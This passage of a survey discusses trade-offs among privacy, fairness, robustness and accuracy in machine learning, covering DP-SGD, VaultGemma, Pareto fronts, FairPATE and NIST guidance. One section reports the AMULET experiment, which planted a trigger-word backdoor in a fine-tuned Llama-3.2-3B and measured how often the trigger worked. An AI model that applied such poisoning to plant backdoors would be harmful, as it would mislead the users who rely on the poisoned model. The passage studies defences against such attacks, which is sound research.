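Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found similar effects for groups of people. They trained a model to classify gender from 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones, and DP-SGD reduced its accuracy more on the darker-skinned faces. However, the darker-skinned faces came from a different dataset, so skin colour may not be the only cause. They also trained a model to classify tweets as positive or negative, using 60,000 in Standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. DP-SGD again reduced accuracy more for the smaller group.

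A group's size doesn't fully determine how much accuracy it loses under private training. In a set of animal photographs, reptiles were fairly rare, yet the private model classified them well. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) found that, on two datasets about people, the minority didn't always lose more accuracy. In one case, men lost more than women, even though the ordinary model was less accurate for women.

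*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation, for small networks, of why private training harms some groups more than others. A group does worse if it has fewer examples, if its distinguishing features are weaker, or if its gradients are larger, because clipping shrinks larger gradients more. A large group can therefore still do worse if its features are weak or its gradients are large.

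Berrada, De and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, argued that differentially private training need not cause large accuracy losses or widen gaps between groups. They pre-trained networks on public or other non-sensitive images and used DP-SGD only to fine-tune them on the data they wanted to protect. They measured AUC on two sets of chest X-rays, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. AUC is the probability that a model gives a random X-ray with a certain finding a higher score than a random one without it.

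| Dataset and measure | Without privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, AUC | 89.97% | 89.24% | 86.34% |
| MIMIC-CXR, AUC | 81.14% | 79.53% | 76.40% |
| ImageNet, accuracy | 89.9% | 88.5% | 86.8% |

The losses at ε = 8 are small, but the formal protection is weak, since it still allows one person's record to make a result almost 3,000 times as likely. With the much stronger guarantee of ε = 1, the X-ray models lost 4 to 5 points.

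Berrada and colleagues then compared results on MIMIC-CXR for groups defined by combinations of age, sex and race. Over 20 training runs, the gaps between each group's AUC and the overall AUC were not systematically larger in the private models. The difference between private and ordinary models averaged about zero for groups of all sizes, though it varied more for small groups.

Pre-training alone can't explain the contrast with the earlier results, because Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also started from pre-trained networks for faces and animals. Berrada and colleagues also used much larger batches and a network design better suited to DP-SGD, tuned the amount of noise, and averaged the model's parameters over training. Larger batches had already narrowed the gap in the MNIST experiments, although they also increased ε there.

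Berrada and colleagues suspect that the wide gaps in earlier work came from inaccurate private models, not from privacy itself. They found similar gaps in private and ordinary models even when they trained on smaller datasets from earlier studies, without pre-training. This is good evidence that private training need not widen the gaps, but it doesn't rule out harm to some small groups. Berrada and colleagues acknowledge that a group may need a minimum size, and advise developers to check their own application.

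### The cost of a private language model

Berrada and colleagues' guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. For a language model, most of the risk lies in pre-training, because the model may memorize personal information from web pages and later reproduce it. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes how Google defended against this by training a language model with 1 billion parameters using DP-SGD from the start, with ε at most 2.

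Google's researchers tested VaultGemma, which was trained with differential privacy, on about a million samples of its training text and found no passage that it reproduced, even approximately. All the earlier and later Gemma models they trained without differential privacy reproduced some passages. VaultGemma used the same data and much the same training recipe as Gemma 2, which suggests that differential privacy explains the difference.

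The formal guarantee, however, protects sequences of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), not people. A document could appear in the training data up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy separately, so ε for seven copies of one sequence together could be as high as 14. Personal information that appears on many different pages may also have weaker protection.

This protection lowered the model's scores on ordinary tasks. The table compares the model with Gemma 3 1B, a model of similar size without differential privacy, and with the older GPT-2.

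| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.78% | 71.34% | 51.10% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.09% | 61.04% | 47.91% |
| SIQA (questions about social situations) | 46.16% | 49.28% | not reported |
| TriviaQA (factual trivia) | 11.24% | 39.75% | 6.00% |

The largest loss was on trivia. This fits Feldman's argument about memorization, since many such facts probably appear in only a few documents. But differential privacy may not account for the whole gap, because Gemma 3 also has a newer design and training recipe.

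Google's researchers estimate that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. To limit the effect of the noise, they trained with very large batches of about 518,000 sequences each, using 2,048 specialized chips. A developer with less computing power might have to accept a worse model or weaker privacy.

VaultGemma also makes more factual errors when it writes freely. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured the share of correct statements in the models' answers. On science topics, VaultGemma averaged 39.5 per cent, compared with 50.4 per cent for Gemma 3 1B and 39.1 per cent for GPT-2.

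## Multi-objective optimization and the choice among trade-offs

Defences like those tested above usually leave a developer with several models, each better than the others at something. Multi-objective optimization searches for good solutions under several goals at once, without first merging the goals into one score. Vassilev and colleagues call it a "promising practical approach" to the trade-offs. For this method they cite only two editions of an economics book by Vilfredo Pareto (d. 1923), so readers will need other sources on how to apply it to machine learning.

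### The Pareto front

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. Yaghini, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Impartiality to Walk on the Pareto Frontier*, write this in terms of losses, where ℓᵢ(θ) is the loss of model θ on objective i and lower is better. Model θ′ dominates θ if

ℓᵢ(θ′) ≤ ℓᵢ(θ) for every i, and ℓⱼ(θ′) < ℓⱼ(θ) for at least one j

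The models that no achievable model dominates form the Pareto front.

The 2025 edition of NIST AI 100-2 illustrates this with a hypothetical plot of accuracy against adversarial robustness. The achievable models fill a region whose outer edge is the front. Any model in the interior is a bad choice, because another model is better on one attribute and no worse on the other. Vassilev and colleagues write that there is usually no mathematically best trade-off. If one model is best on every attribute, the front is that single point and the search finds it.

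In section 4.1.3 they advise researchers who propose a defence to measure all the attributes together and compare the defence with others on such a plot. They acknowledge that this takes more resources, and that the plot can't rank two defences if each is better on a different axis. They also describe results from different papers as "routinely incomparable", so the defences must be tested under the same conditions. A plot that mixed published figures for different attacks would be misleading.

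### Five models and a weighted sum

Suppose a developer has trained five models. The figures are invented, but B and C resemble the TRADES models with a low and a high weight on robustness, respectively.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 0% |
| B | 88% | 49% |
| C | 85% | 57% |
| D | 84% | 50% |
| E | 86.5% | 51% |

C dominates D, and so does E, so there is no reason to use D. The other four models form the front.

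The usual shortcut is to choose a weight w between 0 and 1 and pick the model with the highest value of

w × clean accuracy + (1 − w) × robust accuracy

B has 3 points more clean accuracy than C and 8 points less robust accuracy, so they tie when 3w = 8(1 − w), which gives w ≈ 0.727. A and B tie when 7w = 49(1 − w), which gives w = 0.875. The weighted sum is highest for C when w is below 0.727, for B when w is between 0.727 and 0.875, and for A when w is above 0.875. The weight works as an exchange rate, so a developer who chooses B this way values one point of clean accuracy at between 2.7 and 7 points of robust accuracy, perhaps without realizing it.

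No weight selects E, although E is on the front. On a plot, E lies just below the straight line from B to C. At 86.5 per cent clean accuracy, that line is at 53 per cent robust accuracy and E is at 51. A weighted sum never selects a point below the line between two other models, yet E can be the right choice. For example, if a contract requires at least 50 per cent robust accuracy, E has the highest clean accuracy of the models that qualify.

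The developer could beat E by picking B or C at random for each input. This would give 86.5 per cent clean accuracy and at least 53 per cent robust accuracy on average. But the system might then approve a loan application and later reject the same one.

### Choosing the balance after training

Most robust training methods put a weight like this into the loss, as TRADES does. *Sparse Mixture Once-for-all Adversarial Training* (2023) points out that a fixed weight gives a model with a fixed trade-off. To get another point on the front, the developer has to train again, which takes a lot of compute.

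Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Once-for-All Adversarial Training*, avoided this by making the weight an input to the network. NIST cites their paper as evidence that robustness costs accuracy, but its main contribution is a way to adjust the balance. The loss for each training example is

(1 − λ) × loss on the clean image + λ × loss on the attacked image

For each example, the trainer draws λ at random from 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1 and gives it to the network along with the example. Small additional networks use λ to rescale and shift the signals after each normalization step, so the same parameters behave differently for different values of λ. After training, the user sets λ. Wang and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car could favour robustness in a hostile environment and accuracy elsewhere.

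Their first version failed because clean and attacked images produce signals with different averages and spreads, and one set of normalization statistics couldn't fit both. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, changing λ from 1 to 0.1 barely moved robust accuracy from 62 per cent, and clean accuracy stayed below 94 per cent. With separate statistics for λ = 0 and for all other values, a single model ranged from 94.43 per cent clean and 62.16 per cent robust accuracy to 97.07 per cent clean and 37.32 per cent robust. Over that range, robust accuracy fell by about 9 points for each point of clean accuracy gained. The model also worked at values of λ not used in training.

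These robust accuracies come from a seven-step version of the attack used in training. The method kept its advantage under three other attacks, but all four attacks use the model's gradient, so a more varied set might produce lower accuracies.

Wang and colleagues compared their model with an "empirical Pareto frontier", which they made by training a separate network for each of several fixed weights. Their single model sometimes did better than this frontier, which would be impossible if the frontier were a true Pareto front. It showed only the best results that one method had reached. Any front drawn from trained models has the same limitation, and a new model may surpass it, as one did in 2023 when it overtook TRADES on CIFAR-10.

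### A front for fairness, privacy and accuracy

Yaghini and colleagues object to weighted sums for a different reason. Tuning a weight, or setting an arbitrary limit on one attribute while optimizing another, lets engineers decide questions that affect the public. They propose showing the whole Pareto front to regulators, who would then set limits on privacy loss and unfairness, much as they limit emissions from cars. Developers could pursue accuracy within those limits.

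Their main method, FairPATE, builds on an alternative to DP-SGD called PATE. The trainer divides the private data among many "teacher" models, which vote on labels for public data. A "student" model learns from the noisy results of these votes. PATE discards examples on which the teachers disagree, because answering them uses more of the privacy budget. FairPATE also discards an example if its label would push the gap between groups above a limit γ. The gap is the difference in how often the groups receive a given label. The finished model applies the same limit to users' queries and refuses to answer some of them. Coverage is the share of queries it answers.

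The task was to classify gender in UTKFace, a set of face photographs, with race as the protected attribute. With ε = 3 and γ = 0.05, the model answered 84 per cent of queries. Relaxing γ to 0.1 at the same ε let it answer 89 per cent and raised accuracy by 1.5 per cent. Yaghini and colleagues consider this choice a social one that the algorithm's designer shouldn't make.

The next table compares four methods on UTKFace when the researchers gave priority to fairness.

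| Method | ε | Largest gap between groups | Accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairPATE | 8.65 | 0.01 | 83.8% | 78% |
| DP-SGD with a fairness penalty | 8.0 | 0.01 | 81.2% | 72% |
| PATE, then a fairness filter on the student's data | 10.0 | 0.01 | 82.6% | 82% |
| PATE, then a fairness penalty on the student | 10.0 | 0.01 | 81.4% | 74% |

FairPATE dominates only the last method. DP-SGD has the lowest accuracy and coverage, but no method dominates it because its ε is slightly smaller. As the number of measures grows, fewer models are worse than another model on all of them, so the Pareto front excludes fewer models.

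Leaving out a measure can also be misleading. FairPATE was more accurate in this comparison than when the researchers gave priority to accuracy (82.9 per cent), probably because it answered 78 per cent of queries instead of 97 per cent. Refusals also have drawbacks that the table doesn't show. Whether a person gets an answer depends partly on the answers that earlier people received, and someone still has to decide the refused cases.

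Part of the conflict between fairness and privacy came from the order of the steps. Yaghini and colleagues proved that filtering private data for fairness before private training weakens the guarantee. For two groups, and some further assumptions, ε grows by a factor of

2 + ⌈2γ / (1 − γ)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With γ = 0.05 the factor is 3, so a nominal ε of 1 becomes 3. Checking fairness on public data, or filtering the model's answers after training, adds nothing to ε. For this reason, their description of the trade-offs on their front as "irreconcilable" goes too far. A better design had already removed one of them, and another might remove more.

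They also found that the front's shape varied between datasets, although it was very similar for UTKFace and another face dataset with the same task. They conclude that a regulator could set limits using a similar public dataset without seeing a company's private data, but one matching pair of datasets is weak evidence for this.

### How a defence changes other risks

A developer can't plot every attribute against every other, so it helps to know which side effects to expect from a defence. Gittens and colleagues surveyed trade-offs among all four attributes in 2022. In *SoK*, Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) criticized earlier surveys for not systematically studying the causes. They conjectured that most side effects arise because defences change how much a model overfits or memorizes its training data.

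Their framework lists how each defence changes certain factors, such as the distance of training records from the decision boundary, and how each risk responds to those factors. Combining the lists gives a prediction of how a defence will affect a risk. For example, they predict that adversarial training will make membership inference attacks more effective, as Song and colleagues found.

The lists also suggest that DP-SGD can make adversarial examples easier to find, because it leaves training records closer to the decision boundary and makes the loss less smooth. By contrast, *Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Douglas and Lu, 2023) describes privacy and robustness as compatible, citing methods designed to provide both. Both claims can be true, since a method designed for both properties may provide robustness that ordinary DP-SGD doesn't.

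According to Duddu and colleagues, group fairness can improve privacy against one attack and weaken it against another. It makes a model's outputs for different groups harder to tell apart, which hinders attacks that infer a person's race or sex. But it can also bring training records closer to the decision boundary, which helps membership inference. A plot with a single "privacy" axis would therefore show a gain or a loss depending on which attack was used to measure privacy.

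Duddu and colleagues used the framework to predict two interactions that nobody had studied, and their experiments confirmed both. However, the framework predicts only the direction of an effect, and several factors can have opposing effects. In practice, the outcome often depends on the size of the effect, as a later experiment on poisoning shows.

*AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) introduced a software library for testing such side effects. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, to classify 67,349 short texts as positive or negative. They inserted a meaningless trigger word into some training texts and changed the label to one the attacker wanted. The table shows how often the trigger produced the attacker's label on new texts.

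| Poisoned records | Ordinary training | DP-SGD, ε = 8 | DP-SGD, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

DP-SGD limits the influence of each record, so it suppresses a few planted records but not thousands that all push the model the same way. Privacy therefore appears to greatly improve robustness to poisoning in a test with only 67 poisoned records, but to have no effect in a test with only 3,367. DP-SGD also lowered clean accuracy by up to 2 points at ε = 8 and up to 7.6 points at ε = 1.

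Other side effects were small or inconsistent. Adversarial training, for instance, had no clear effect on attacks that infer race or sex from census records and photographs. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) describes possible harms for every pair among fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and uncertainty estimates, but these results suggest that a possible interaction won't necessarily be large in a given system.

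Developers may also have more freedom than a Pareto front suggests. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a 2026 conference paper, studies collections of models with nearly the same accuracy. Simple, interpretable models in such a collection tended to protect privacy but were easy to attack. If an attack defeats one model, the developer can switch to another that remains accurate. But releasing more of the models also gives an attacker more information about the training data, which is a drawback of the proposal to publish a whole front. If a developer trains ten models on the same records with ε = 1 each and releases them all, the guarantee for the set, calculated by simple addition, is only ε = 10.

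### Why the front doesn't settle the choice

After removing the dominated models, a developer still has to decide how much of one attribute to give up to improve another. The attributes have no common unit. Robust accuracy is a percentage of inputs, ε bounds a ratio of probabilities, and a fairness gap is a difference between groups. Mathematics alone therefore cannot determine whether lowering ε from 3 to 2 is worth losing one percentage point of accuracy.

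Rescaling the measures doesn't solve this. A common method gives the worst candidate 0 and the best candidate 1 on each measure. Applied to the five invented models with equal weights, it gives B the highest score, 0.61 against 0.55 for C. Removing A, which has no robustness and which the developer would never use, shrinks the range of clean accuracy from 11 points to 4. C then has the highest score, 0.63 against 0.50 for B, even though neither model has changed.

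The front depends on how the researcher measures each attribute. If a stronger attack lowered C's robust accuracy from 57 to 48 per cent and left B's unchanged, B would dominate C. The choice of fairness measure matters just as much, since a model can satisfy one and fail another. Choosing the measures is therefore partly a judgement about which harms matter.

Choosing weights raises the same question more explicitly. Xu and colleagues' remedy for uneven robustness raised clean accuracy in the worst class but lowered the average. If the classes were groups of people, two readers could both interpret this result correctly and still disagree about the change. Judging by clean accuracy alone, someone who wanted the greatest total benefit would reject it, while someone who put the worst-off first would accept it.

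### Guidance on choosing

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, states that analysis can reveal trade-offs and their extent but can't determine how to resolve them. That depends on the values at stake, and organizations should resolve them in a transparent and justifiable way. The chapter recommends consulting a broad set of interested parties and using human judgement to choose measures and thresholds. It also raises the question of whether AI is an appropriate tool for the task, which a plot of candidate models doesn't address.

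Two passages come closer to a rule. NIST treats validity and reliability as necessary for the other attributes, which suggests that a system must meet a minimum standard on them before anyone weighs the rest. It also says that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristics. Taken literally, this would mean choosing the model whose weakest attribute scores highest, but identifying the weakest attribute requires a common scale for comparing attributes, which is missing. A revision of the framework is in progress.

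Sanderson and colleagues catalogue ten interactions between attributes, including some where the attributes support each other and some that depend on circumstances, such as robust training improving accuracy when data are scarce. Developers can use the catalogue to learn which interactions to look for, but it has no rule for choosing among trade-offs.

A follow-up, Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI*, compares five approaches:

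- Let the most important attribute win. This is quick but ignores how much the others lose.
- Start from a specific failure, accept a loss elsewhere to prevent it, and add safeguards. A bank might collect face images to stop impersonators, then take extra steps to protect the images.
- Map how each design option affects each attribute. This makes the options visible early, but the map soon becomes complicated.
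- Rank the options by a weighted sum of rescaled scores. This has the problems described above, and some values, such as equality, are hard to express as a number.
- Apply six conditions from medical ethics. There must be a good justification for putting one attribute first, a realistic chance that the sacrifice will work, and no morally better alternative. The loss must be as small as possible, its harmful effects must be kept to a minimum, and the people affected must receive impartial treatment.

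The six conditions are the most demanding of these. They exclude D, which fails the requirement to keep the loss as small as possible, because C gives up less clean accuracy and is more robust. But they don't settle the choice among B, C and E. Sanderson and colleagues accept that developers with different ethical theories will justify different trade-offs, and that no single approach suits every organization.

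None of this guidance provides a principled method for picking one model from the front. Removing dominated models is principled once people have agreed on the measures, and so is setting minimum standards if they have an independent basis, such as a law or a known level of harm. Beyond that, Sanderson and colleagues propose that organizations identify conflicts early, set priorities and weights, and record their reasons. Such a record lets the people affected see who chose the weights and challenge the decision, though it can't prove that the weights are right.
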